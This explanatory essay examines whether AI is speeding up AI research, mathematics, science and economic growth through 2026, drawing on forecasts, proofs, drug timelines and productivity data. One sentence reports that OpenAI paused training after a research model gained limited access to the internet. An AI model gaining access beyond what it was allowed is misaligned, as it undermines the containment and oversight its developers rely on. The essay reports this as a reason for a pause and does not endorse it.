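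The first two steps are sensitive to their inputs. The table assumes that algorithms normally provide half of all progress.

| Overall pace | Pace of progress in algorithms | Labour speed-up needed if labour's exponent is 1/2 | If it is 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 | 4 |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 | 6 |
| 1.9 times | 2.8 times | 8 | 22 |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 | 125 |

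No overall pace in this table would have surprised METR. At the low end, the labour speed-up is close to Kwa's estimate for mid-2026, so it does not require any dramatic change since then.

Cotra's second step also assumes that labour and computing power can replace each other fairly well. If the elasticity of substitution were 0.5, unlimited labour could at most double the rate at which algorithms improve. So if AI labour has tripled that rate, a shortage of computing power limits progress less than some sceptics expect.

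The third step suggests that the required speed-up could be well above ten. A normal year's threefold gain in efficiency takes a threefold rise in research inputs, according to Cunningham and colleagues' figures. If algorithms improved at twice that pace for a year, they would become nine times as efficient instead of three, and new ideas would be three times as hard to find as after a normal year. Researchers would then need six times the usual research input to maintain the doubled pace, which means 36 times the labour if labour's exponent is 1/2. They would already need about ten times the labour after five months. At triple the normal pace, they would need more than 700 times the labour after a full year.

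Cotra's tenfold estimate therefore makes sense if AI has been the main cause of the acceleration for only a few months, which roughly matches METR's account. It also makes sense if AI research gets harder more slowly than those figures imply, which would make the loop stronger than Cunningham and colleagues thought.

According to Cotra, a naive extrapolation in which the acceleration compounds gives superintelligence within a year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a similar date for full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors. Such forecasts assume that the speed-up keeps growing, but METR could measure only one year of faster progress.

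### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

The futurist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam argued the opposite in September, less than six weeks before METR's report. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he accepts that AI already helps to improve itself and expects it to progress extremely fast compared with nearly any other technology. But he calculates that this feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, and that companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down.

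He also argues that real AI research is much harder than the tests suggest. In August 2026, reviewers rejected machine-learning papers that AI had written as an experiment, which gives his argument some support. But the leading conferences also reject most papers by people, and reviewers accept a paper only if they think it is original and important. An AI company only needs changes that improve its next model, and it can often measure whether they do.

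METR's findings count against Naam's claim that there were no signs of acceleration. They don't refute his main argument, because a loop too weak for self-sustaining acceleration can still speed up progress for a while. Cunningham and colleagues also judged the loop too weak, but their central estimate gave it more than half the strength needed. Naam acknowledges that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

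### A one-off doubling or a loop that feeds itself

A company could make twice its usual progress in a year for several reasons. It might make one unusually large advance and then return to its old pace. It might adopt a tool that makes everyone faster but never improves, so the pace jumps and then fades as ideas get harder to find. Its AI might improve just enough to maintain the new pace. Or each improvement in AI might speed up research by more than the next improvement requires, so the pace keeps rising.

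The numbers below are invented, for a company whose models used to gain 7.5 index points every six months.

| Points gained | One large advance | A tool that never improves | AI that just maintains the new pace | Self-sustaining acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First six months | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Second six months | 7.5 | 12 | 15 | 19 |
| Third six months | 7.5 | 10 | 15 | 23 |
| Fourth six months | 7.5 | 9 | 15 | 29 |
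| Two years together | 37.5 | 46 | 60 | 86 |

The last two columns differ by only four points after one year, a gap that a single model's score could easily obscure, but by 26 points after two years.

The evidence so far is strongest against a single large advance. Anthropic's unreleased models scored too high for Mythos to have been a single jump with the pace otherwise unchanged, though Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could support that view. The unreleased models also raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7, in a recent Anthropic document, to METR's 1.9. But there isn't yet enough data to distinguish a lasting doubling from continuing acceleration.

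Even a lasting doubling of the pace would require some feedback, because the pace stays higher only if research effort keeps growing faster than before. If METR is right that AI causes most of the current speed-up, AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain the current pace.

### Slowing down on purpose

Companies or governments could also slow the loop deliberately. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic, in its June essay, called for a global mechanism to pause AI development and verify that everyone complies. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to improve its models more slowly.

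OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August, according to Axios. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI described this second pause in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. Pauses like these delay progress by a few weeks but don't change how strongly each generation of AI speeds up the next. The real delay may be shorter, because researchers can keep thinking and planning during a pause.

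Amodei's proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also from November, would apply to every generation of models. He suggests legislation requiring frontier AI companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

A waiting period slows progress most when the loop is fastest. Suppose each generation of AI doubles the efficiency of the algorithms. If a generation takes four months, efficiency rises eightfold in a year. Adding two to three months to each generation cuts that to three- to fourfold. If AI shortened each generation to one month, efficiency would rise about 4,000-fold in a year without the waiting period but only 8- to 16-fold with it. The rule would also prevent the kind of singularity that Ord describes, because it sets a minimum time for each generation.

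Companies might try to avoid the rule by releasing many slightly better models internally, none of them "much stronger" than the one before. Regulators would have to measure improvement since the last approved model rather than the latest one. They would also need to know when a company's staff first got access to each model. Companies don't normally publish that date, though METR obtained it from Anthropic.

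## 2024 to 2026: AI in mathematics, biology and other sciences

Technological progress could still stagnate if AI sped up only AI research, because most technology comes from other fields. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI will probably speed up other fields too, bringing a century of technological progress in under ten years, starting soon after AI does as much research as all human researchers together. In 2026, AI helped to solve some of the most famous problems in mathematics. Its results in biology were harder to confirm, because biologists have to test ideas on living things.

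### The workforce behind a century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the idea production function with λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4. If research effort grows by 4% a year, technology grows by 1.25% a year, and a century at that rate makes it about 3.5 times as advanced. Fitting this into ten years takes two increases in research effort:

- Effort has to jump 21.5-fold at the start to make technology grow ten times as fast, because 21.5^0.75 is 10.
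- Ideas then get harder to find ten times as fast, so effort has to grow by 40% a year to keep up, or 29-fold over the decade.

Together these amount to about a 620-fold increase. The world has roughly 10 million researchers, so the claim requires the equivalent of 215 million on the first day and about 6 billion ten years later. If researchers duplicated more of each other's work, with λ at 0.5 and r unchanged, the ten-year figure would be 29 billion.

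AI could supply such a workforce quickly if current trends continued. The number of AI systems of a given ability that companies can run has been growing about 25-fold a year, because the cost of running each one falls tenfold and companies have 2.5 times as many chips. At that pace, an AI workforce equivalent to 10 million researchers would grow to the equivalent of 6 billion in two years, or in four years if it grew only fivefold a year.

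The weaker assumption is that research needs only thinking. Chemists also need equipment, and some experiments depend on the results of others. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by multiplying the required increase in research effort by ten, from roughly 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold, or the equivalent of 100 billion researchers. But they also consider a more pessimistic model, in which extra researchers soon run out of work they can do in parallel. In that model, even a ten-million-fold increase in effort makes technology grow only about 13 times as fast, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that the case is no longer clear if this model is right.

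They also point out that the claim is about average progress, so it could be true even if some fields stay slow. If a fifth of research sped up fiftyfold and the rest didn't speed up at all, the average pace would be nearly eleven times as fast. That would satisfy the definition, but patients might still wait as long as before for new medicines.

### Six months in mathematics

In May 2026 an OpenAI model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a fairly well-known problem in geometry. Six months later, AI had helped solve problems that mathematicians had expected to remain unsolved for decades.

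The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for an answer to whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how its agents found that it can:

1. On 1 September staff set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems and some easier ones. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that flows stay smooth and others that they can break down.
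2. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the Euler equations, in about 50 hours.
3. Staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising problem, moved agents to it from the others and gave them the Euler solution.
4. They used the coding tool Codex to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the rest.
5. A group of about 10,000 agents found the solution 88 hours after the start. Another model then took 17 hours to turn it into a form that a computer could check.

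The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens (short pieces of text) on this problem, or about 13 million each. Their solution is a vortex that narrows and stretches as it spins faster, under a smooth outside force. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been using Anthropic's models on similar problems. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up their method after hearing about their work, but OpenAI says that neither its staff nor its agents saw any of it. People devised the method, which Scientific American traces to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They saw that the outside force, which most experts ignored, might make the equations break down. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge proved that the equations can break down even without such a force.

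In October Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted two assumptions that computer scientists had used for years to argue that many other problems are hard. The assumptions were that finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers takes about n² steps, and that finding the shortest routes between every pair of n places takes about n³. An internal Anthropic model produced the original proof, which the two researchers simplified and strengthened. The result matters a great deal to theory but has not affected any software so far. The new exponents are 1.9992 and 2.9995, so for a list of a million numbers the saving is about 1%, ignoring any extra work the new method may need.

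On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, limits how far the number of primes can differ from a simple estimate. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. An earlier attempt by Claude, which Anthropic described in August, failed to prove the hypothesis but produced a smaller result.

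Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that superforecasters had put the chance of AI solving another Millennium problem by the end of the year at 10%, and that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof. The new proof may not be the first, because Alessandro Maria Masullo had already shared a 900-page draft, written without AI, that mathematicians are still checking.

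On 2 December, Google DeepMind published a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, which predicts how often certain number systems fail to have unique factorisation into primes. Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that a team of AI agents did the work under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano.

In all of these cases, experts guided or edited the work, or decided which problem deserved more agents. The results are strong evidence that a few people with enough computing power can now do mathematics that large numbers of people had failed to do, but only weak evidence that AI can run a research programme alone.

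### Why mathematics suits AI

A mathematical experiment needs only computing time, not a laboratory. An AI agent can try an idea, find that it fails and try another within minutes, and thousands of agents can do this together.

Mathematical results are also easy to check. In July Alpöge used Anthropic's Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old claim about when a system of polynomials can be reversed. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* explains that the counterexample was hard to find but simple enough for a mathematician to verify by hand.

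Long proofs need a computer. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI can write a proof precisely enough for software to check every step. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines of Lean, and Alpöge says that the written version takes up more than 250,000 pages, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*. At 20 pages a day, one person would need 34 years to read it. Mathematicians verified it in about a day. The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes what they checked:

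- Experts had already examined the statement of the hypothesis in Lean's standard library.
- Dozens of people ran the code and got the same result.
- Two separate tools confirmed that the code proved that exact statement, rather than something similar.
- Several independent programs checked the proof itself. Two of these come with their own proof, based on set theory, that they cannot accept a false one.

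Masullo's draft is less than half a percent as long, and checking it has taken far more time because people have to read it.

Success in mathematics may not carry over to fields where nobody can check the answers quickly, because AI companies train their models heavily on problems that a computer can check. Williams suggests that AI may be able to solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

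A proof can also be checked without being understood. Mathematicians value famous problems partly for the new methods that a solution should bring, and nobody can yet say what Alpöge's proof will contribute. Help in understanding shorter proofs may come quickly. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) appeared in the same month as the result it simplifies.

### Twenty-one hours to find an enzyme

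In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. The search took about 20,000 agent-hours, roughly the number of hours one person works in ten years. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that the system's function was still unknown in early October. It also reports that a researcher formerly at the University of Copenhagen called the finding essentially the same as unpublished work that a team there had shared with Claude.

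The search took only 21 hours because the DNA sequences were already in a database. To find out what the enzymes do, biologists have to make them, put them into cells and see what changes. More agents can suggest better tests, but they can't make the cells grow faster. The discovery may be as useful as CRISPR or have no use, and the speed of the search doesn't help predict which.

### Nine years to develop a drug

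Insilico Medicine used AI to identify a protein called TNIK as a drug target and to design molecules that block it. The resulting drug, rentosertib, is one of the first for which AI was used in both steps. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. The times below are approximate, and the last row is an assumption.

| Stage | Period | Months |
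|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target and designing the drug | mid-2019 to early 2021 | 18 |
| Animal safety tests and preparation for trials | early 2021 to early 2022 | 12 |
| Safety trials in healthy people and preparation for the next trial | early 2022 to mid-2023 | 16 |
| First trial in patients | mid-2023 to late 2024 | 17 |
| Larger trials and approval | assumed | 48 |
| Total | | 111 |

If AI had done all the design work instantly, the drug would have reached the end of its first patient trial 29% sooner. The whole path to approval would be 16% shorter, taking seven years and nine months instead of nine years and three months. Even these figures overstate the saving, because the design stage included making and testing dozens of molecules in a laboratory.

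Xu and colleagues (2025) reported the patient trial in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*. After twelve weeks of treatment, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air on average, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. Only 18 of the 71 patients received that dose, so a larger trial could easily give a different result. The whole trial took about 17 months, mostly to find patients, follow them up and analyse the results, and better organisation could shorten much of that.

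A long delay doesn't by itself limit how many drugs arrive each year. If companies started ten times as many projects today and could find enough patients, ten times as many drugs would arrive nine years later. AI could also help by choosing better drug candidates. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, so doubling the success rate would double the number of new medicines from the same trials, which would help far more than finishing 18 months sooner.

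The delay does matter when each project needs the results of the last. Even with instant design, a decade has room for only one nine-year project, compared with about eleven in a century. To make a century of medical progress in a decade, researchers would therefore need another way to learn most of what they now learn from trials.

### Simulation and automated laboratories

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to find such ways. AI systems could reanalyse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and plan each remaining experiment with the equivalent of years of thought. They could direct human technicians at first, and robots could later take over the laboratory work.

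Google DeepMind's AlphaFold is the best example so far of AI's use in science. It has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse say this would in some ways have taken millions of researcher-years by experiment. But a protein's structure doesn't fully explain what the protein does in a living body, and AlphaFold removed only one of the bottlenecks in drug development. The number of new medicines approved each year hasn't multiplied since.

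A robotic laboratory in California tested the other part of the reply. Szymanski and colleagues (2023) reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that it had run 353 experiments in 17 days, about 21 a day, and made 41 of 58 target materials. Leeman and colleagues (2024) re-examined the data in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that the laboratory had made no new materials, because the software had misidentified many of the products. Nobody had a tool that could check the identity of a powder as reliably as Lean checks a proof. Better AI should reduce such errors, but until it does, automated laboratories may produce results faster than people can verify them.

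### Could AI slow science down?

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI might make science slower. The number of papers published each year rose about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015 without a similar rise in progress. They compare using AI to produce more papers to adding lanes to a motorway when a toll booth is causing the delay.

In their account, the bottleneck is scientists' limited attention. When too many papers appear, researchers keep citing the famous ones and miss unfamiliar ideas. Scientists who know this have a reason to choose safer research. AI would make both problems worse by making papers easier to write.

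They also worry about errors. Machine learning had already led to faulty results in more than 600 papers across 30 fields, often because researchers used tools they didn't understand. Reviewers rarely look at the code behind a paper, so mistakes can survive for years while other scientists build on them.

In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) found some support for these fears in 41 million papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But research that used AI covered a roughly 5% narrower range of topics, probably because AI tools work best where there is already plenty of data. The gap in output partly reflects who adopts AI, since ambitious scientists with large teams may do so first. A 5% narrowing also seems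 worth accepting if even a fraction of the extra output is real progress.

Newer tools may have the opposite effect on what scientists read. *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi et al., 2025) found that researchers who wrote with language models produced more papers and cited a more varied set of earlier work. It also found that polished writing was no longer a useful sign of quality, which makes an editor's job harder.

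Narayanan and Kapoor wrote about the AI of 2025, and their argument fits the mathematics of 2026 poorly. The Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs answered questions mathematicians had cared about for generations, and software could check the proofs. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about attention still applies. In October OpenAI released 706 significant results at once, according to Williams, and few of them can have had many careful readers since.

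Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger in fields such as nutrition or psychology, where a wrong paper can look much like a right one. AI could help there too, by rerunning analyses and looking for mistakes before publication, and they recommend such tools. Universities would also have to stop rewarding scientists for the number of papers they write, a change that doesn't require better AI.

### Diminishing returns to intelligence

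Some sceptics think even perfect intelligence would add little in many fields. Noahpinion, an economics blog, collects several versions of this view. The AI researcher François Chollet compares improving intelligence to making a ball rounder, which gains little once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere. He thinks individual people are not quite at that limit, but that tools such as writing and computers already give them many of a machine's advantages.

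Narayanan and Kapoor make the narrower claim that some events, such as elections, are too random for anyone to predict much better than trained people do. The writer Clifford Sosin adds that a clever reasoner can fill the gaps between known facts but needs contact with the world to get new facts.

Chaotic systems such as the weather show how strong this limit can be. Suppose any error in measuring today's weather doubles every two days. Measuring a thousand times more accurately would then extend a useful forecast by only 20 days, and a million times more accurately by 40. The same growth in errors would soon limit a superintelligent forecaster with the same instruments.

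Chollet's view looks wrong for mathematics, or at least premature. The Riemann hypothesis had been open for 167 years, so people working individually or together were hardly close to the best possible performance. If Masullo's proof is correct, people were about to prove the hypothesis anyway, but more mathematical ability could still have shortened the wait.

Noahpinion argues that AI could be enormously useful even if Chollet is right, because companies can produce more of it. AI could also learn skills that nobody has written down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that one enlarged to the size of Germany would have no bump taller than a millimetre. Its many employees each know different tricks, and AI connected to sensors throughout a factory might discover such tricks much faster. Noahpinion also suggests that some parts of nature follow patterns too complicated for people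 to grasp but regular enough for AI to use, as human language turned out to be.

That last idea is speculative. Most of the examples need new data from sensors or experiments, so they are as much evidence for Sosin's point about contact with the world as against it.

AI could also keep improving steadily despite diminishing returns. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) cautiously estimate that effective compute, which combines more chips with better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. If each equal step in ability took ten times as much effective compute as the last, AI would still improve by one step a year until that growth slowed.

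### Which causes of stagnation AI could remove

The 2026 results are most relevant to the shortage of researchers. Jones's Empty Planet forecast assumes that people have to do the research, but OpenAI assembled 10,000 agents for a single problem in less than a week. In mathematics, at least, a falling birth rate no longer limits research effort. Such agents also largely avoid the burden of knowledge.

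These results are weaker evidence about whether ideas are getting harder to find. AI solved very old problems, but it took an extraordinary amount of effort, as the stagnation forecast would predict for the hardest remaining problems. Genewein and colleagues estimate that running a given AI task gets at least four times cheaper every year, so work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1,000 or less in ten years. On a fixed budget, mathematics would therefore speed up unless the AI work needed for a comparable result at least quadrupled each year. Nobody has yet measured how fast that amount is growing, and six months of famous results are a poor sample, because companies announce their successes and say much less about the problems their agents failed to solve.

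AI's results in mathematics and science have little bearing on other explanations for slow growth. A proof about prime numbers doesn't shorten drug trials or speed up permits for power stations. It also doesn't affect Gordon's argument that some improvements, like indoor plumbing, can happen only once. Even when AI produces a useful invention, companies still have to build it and people have to change how they work, which has historically taken decades.

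## 2024 to 2026: has AI changed economic growth, and how far could it?

American output per hour has grown faster since 2019 than it did in the 2010s, by less than one percentage point a year, and AI probably caused some of the speed-up. Forecasts of AI's future effect range from almost no extra growth to an economy that doubles every year. Much of the disagreement is about how soon machines will do nearly all work.

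### Productivity since 2020

The figures below are for American businesses outside farming. Most come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on 8 December. The figure for 2023 to 2025 is from Sandy Batten's *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* and predates some revisions.

| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| 1947 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
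| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Start of 2023 to third quarter of 2025 | 2.7% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |

An hour of work now produces about 5% more than it would have if productivity had kept growing at 1.5% a year after 2019. Productivity growth since then has been nearly twice the 1.2% a year that Gordon forecast for 2015 to 2040. But it is close to the average since 1947, so growth has so far only returned to normal after a slow decade.

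Short-run productivity figures are unreliable. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, then raised the estimate to 4.9%. It also raised its estimate for the whole year to that quarter to 2.4%, from the 2.1% reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. In March it had cut its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025, which raised measured productivity growth for those years without any change in output.

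Output per hour is also a poor measure of technological progress during an investment boom. If companies give their staff 2% more equipment per hour of work, and capital earns 40% of income, output per hour rises by about 0.8% even without better technology. TFP excludes this effect, but the Bureau publishes TFP figures only once a year, so there is no official figure yet for 2026.

Productivity grew 1.2 percentage points faster from 2023 to 2025 than in the 2010s, and AI could explain part of the difference. By the end of 2025 AI was helping with 5.7% of work tasks, according to Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). If it cut the time those tasks take by a third, it would free about 1.9% of working time. If that happened over three years, it would add roughly 0.6 points a year to productivity growth, which is about half of the difference.

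The true share could easily be much smaller. People may spend the time they save on writing longer memos, and the programmers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI was saving them time when it actually slowed them down. The acceleration also began in early 2023, weeks after ChatGPT came out, when hardly any companies relied on it.

Company profits have risen fast. At nonfinancial corporations, output per hour rose by 5.0% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, and profits per unit of output rose by 18.7%. In manufacturing, output per hour fell by 0.1%. Workers' share of output in businesses outside farming fell to 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Nordhaus counted a rising capital share as one sign of an approaching singularity, but many things affect profits and wages, and these figures don't isolate the effect of AI.

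### Buying AI and benefiting from it

AI adds to GDP when companies buy the equipment for it, even if the equipment is never used. Suppose a company spends $100 billion on data centres, including $60 billion on imported chips. The other $40 billion adds to GDP that year. Productivity gains come later, if other companies use AI to produce more with the same staff.

American growth was weak in the first half of 2025, and some commentators thought only AI spending had prevented a recession. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute disagreed because he thought rising share prices had done more for demand than AI investment, by making shareholders richer. Neither effect is evidence that AI makes anyone more productive.

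The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) explains that official statistics can either overstate or understate AI's effect on the economy. They count the huge spending on equipment immediately, which can overstate AI's immediate contribution. But companies often record the cost of training a model as a running expense instead of an investment, and the statistics may miss much of AI's effect on productivity elsewhere. This kind of uncounted investment produces the dip in the productivity J-curve.

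Technology companies' spending on AI shows what they expect from it. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech's Spending?* (2026) puts their investment at $1 trillion and says productivity may have to nearly triple to justify it. These companies know more about AI than most forecasters do, but they could still lose money, as many knowledgeable railway investors did in the 1840s.

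### Fitting a model to seventy years of automation

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford use the history of automation to project AI's effects. The results below come from the March version, in which they warn that "the numbers may change". The NBER issued a working paper version in November.

In their model, a firm can do each task with people or machines and chooses whichever is cheaper. Suppose a worker makes a part for $4 and a machine makes it for $5. The machine keeps improving, and the firm switches when the machine's cost falls to $4. The switch itself saves nothing, because both methods cost the same at that moment. But if the machine then improves by 3% a year, the part costs about $3 ten years later, while a worker who had not improved would still make it for $4. Automation raises productivity by moving tasks from people,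 who improve slowly, to machines, which improve fast.

To fit the model, Jones and Tonetti use government data on output, capital and labour, which go back about 70 years for the whole economy and 40 for particular industries. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate which tasks machines took over and when, and call this a "heroic measurement". They also assume that the tasks firms automated at any given time had above-average labour costs.

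They find that machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people at the same kinds of work. Without automation, other sources of progress would have contributed almost nothing. If American businesses had kept using machines only for the tasks they did in 1950, 87% of TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared, even as those machines improved. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, attributes around half of past economic growth to automation. Both figures can be right because economic growth includes growth in capital and labour as well as TFP.

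The second half of the paper lets machines take over research tasks too. Automation then produces more ideas, which improve machines, which leads to more automation. Jones and Tonetti run the model forward in two ways:

- If AI continues the pattern of the whole private business sector, growth speeds up for at least 50 years but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If it rose to that level steadily from 2%, people in 2075 would be about 13% richer than if it had stayed at 2%.
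- If AI makes the whole economy automate as fast as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite around 2060.

Even the faster path takes more than thirty years to explode, because the explosion comes only when machines take over the last weak links.

### Why weak links delay acceleration

Suppose people spend half their money on things whose price AI halves every year, and half on things that never get cheaper. If the elasticity of substitution is one-half and workers can change jobs freely, the economy grows by 37% in the first year, 13% in the fifth and 2.5% in the tenth. By then only 3% of spending goes to the things AI makes cheaper. This is Baumol's cost disease, which an economist quoted in *On Not Feeling the AGI* raised as an objection to Davidson's 2021 report.

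But output in this example almost quadruples before growth fades. Weak links limit the size of a boom, but they don't prevent one if AI takes over half the economy at once. The slow growth in Jones and Tonetti's main projection also depends on machines taking over tasks gradually.

Today AI does only a small part of the economy's work, so even enormous improvements add little. If tasks make up a share s of output and AI does x times as much of them, then with an elasticity of one-half

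new output / old output = 1 / (1 − s + s/x)

A tenfold gain on tasks worth 1% of output multiplies total output by 1 / (0.99 + 0.001), or 1.009, a rise of only 0.9%. An unlimited gain would raise output by 1.0%. If the elasticity were 1, the tenfold gain would raise it by 2.3%.

For unlimited gains at any elasticity σ below 1, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

| Share of output that AI improves | Tenfold gain, elasticity 0.5 | Unlimited gain, elasticity 0.5 | Unlimited gain, elasticity 0.2 |
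|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 2% (roughly the share of software) | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 9.9% | 11% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 82% | 100% | 19% |
| 90% | 426% | 900% | 78% |

These formulas assume that nobody changes jobs. If people moved to the remaining tasks when AI took over their work, the tenfold gain in the first row would add about 1.4% instead of 0.9%. The correction is much larger further down the table. When AI does half of everything, moving people and equipment to the other half doubles the limit on output, as in the two-person laboratory. These forecasts therefore depend heavily on how well people can switch occupations, for example from lawyer to electrician.

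### Jones's two scenarios

Jones discusses the same mechanism for a wider audience in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (*Journal of Economic Perspectives*, summer 2026). Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) cites his calculation that GDP would rise by 19% if AI replaced all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs. That matches the last column of the table, where the elasticity is very low, at 0.2. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same change would double GDP.

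He describes two extreme scenarios for the next 25 to 30 years and expects the outcome to fall between them. In one, AI automates software engineering, then AI research, then other research, and finally designs robots for physical work. Growth could then exceed 10% a year. In the other, AI is one more general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet, and American growth stays at 2% a year.

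AI could have a substantial effect even if growth stays at 2%. Jones thinks growth would have slowed without a series of major new technologies, because each one eventually runs out of easy improvements. AI may keep growth at 2% for a few more decades. GDP would then follow its usual trend, even though AI had held off the stagnation that Jones forecast in 2022. Over a longer period, he thinks growth could exceed 5% a year if AI removes nearly all of the weak links.

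On 30 June 2026 Jones went on leave from Stanford and the NBER to become a paid employee of Anthropic, an AI company. He is one of three leading economists whom Google and Anthropic hired between May and July, and *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) reports worries that corporate backing can distort research. According to *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of Jones's article, Anthropic contacted him after he had finished it. Its growth projections are also lower than those of Anthropic's chief executive, so I see little reason to discount it, though his later work deserves more caution.

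### Moll and Imas: 4% to 5% would already be massive

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (September 2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas call growth above 10% a year in rich countries "extremely unlikely" over the next 10 to 15 years, even though they accept that AI's capabilities are exploding. They suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline, but stress that it is very uncertain and not a forecast.

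They recommend thinking first about how much richer people will be in 15 years, and only then about growth rates. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7% a year. One that grows by 16.6% a year is ten times as large after 15 years and a hundred times as large after 30. An economy growing by 30% a year would be about 50 times as large after 15 years.

A slow start raises the growth rate needed later. If the economy grows by 2% a year for the first five years, it has to grow by 6.1% a year over the next ten to double within the 15 years, or by 25% a year to become ten times as large.

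Moll and Imas agree that a textbook growth model can produce an explosion once machines replace labour. They think it needs five assumptions to hold together:

1. AI automates work quickly, and throughout the economy.
2. People keep spending a lot on the things AI automates, instead of on personal services, messy jobs or goods that need scarce materials.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
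4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain.
5. AI automates research, so that technology improves explosively.

The first two obstacles are the strongest. Office software can spread in months, but AI was used in only 5.7% of work tasks, and it was helping people with those rather than doing them alone. As AI makes some things cheaper, people may spend a larger share of their income on nursing, restaurants and houses in good locations.

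The third concerns wages. The writer Martin Ford argued that full automation would shrink the economy, because the people who lose their jobs are also the customers. Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, takes this possibility seriously, although he notes that all the AI growth forecasts in a large collection are positive. The owners of AI would still have income, and demand would hold up if they spent it or invested it in more machines.

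Jones also argues that weak links delay AI's benefits but may make its dangers arrive sooner, because a cyberattacker has to break only one essential link, such as the payment system, to do enormous damage.

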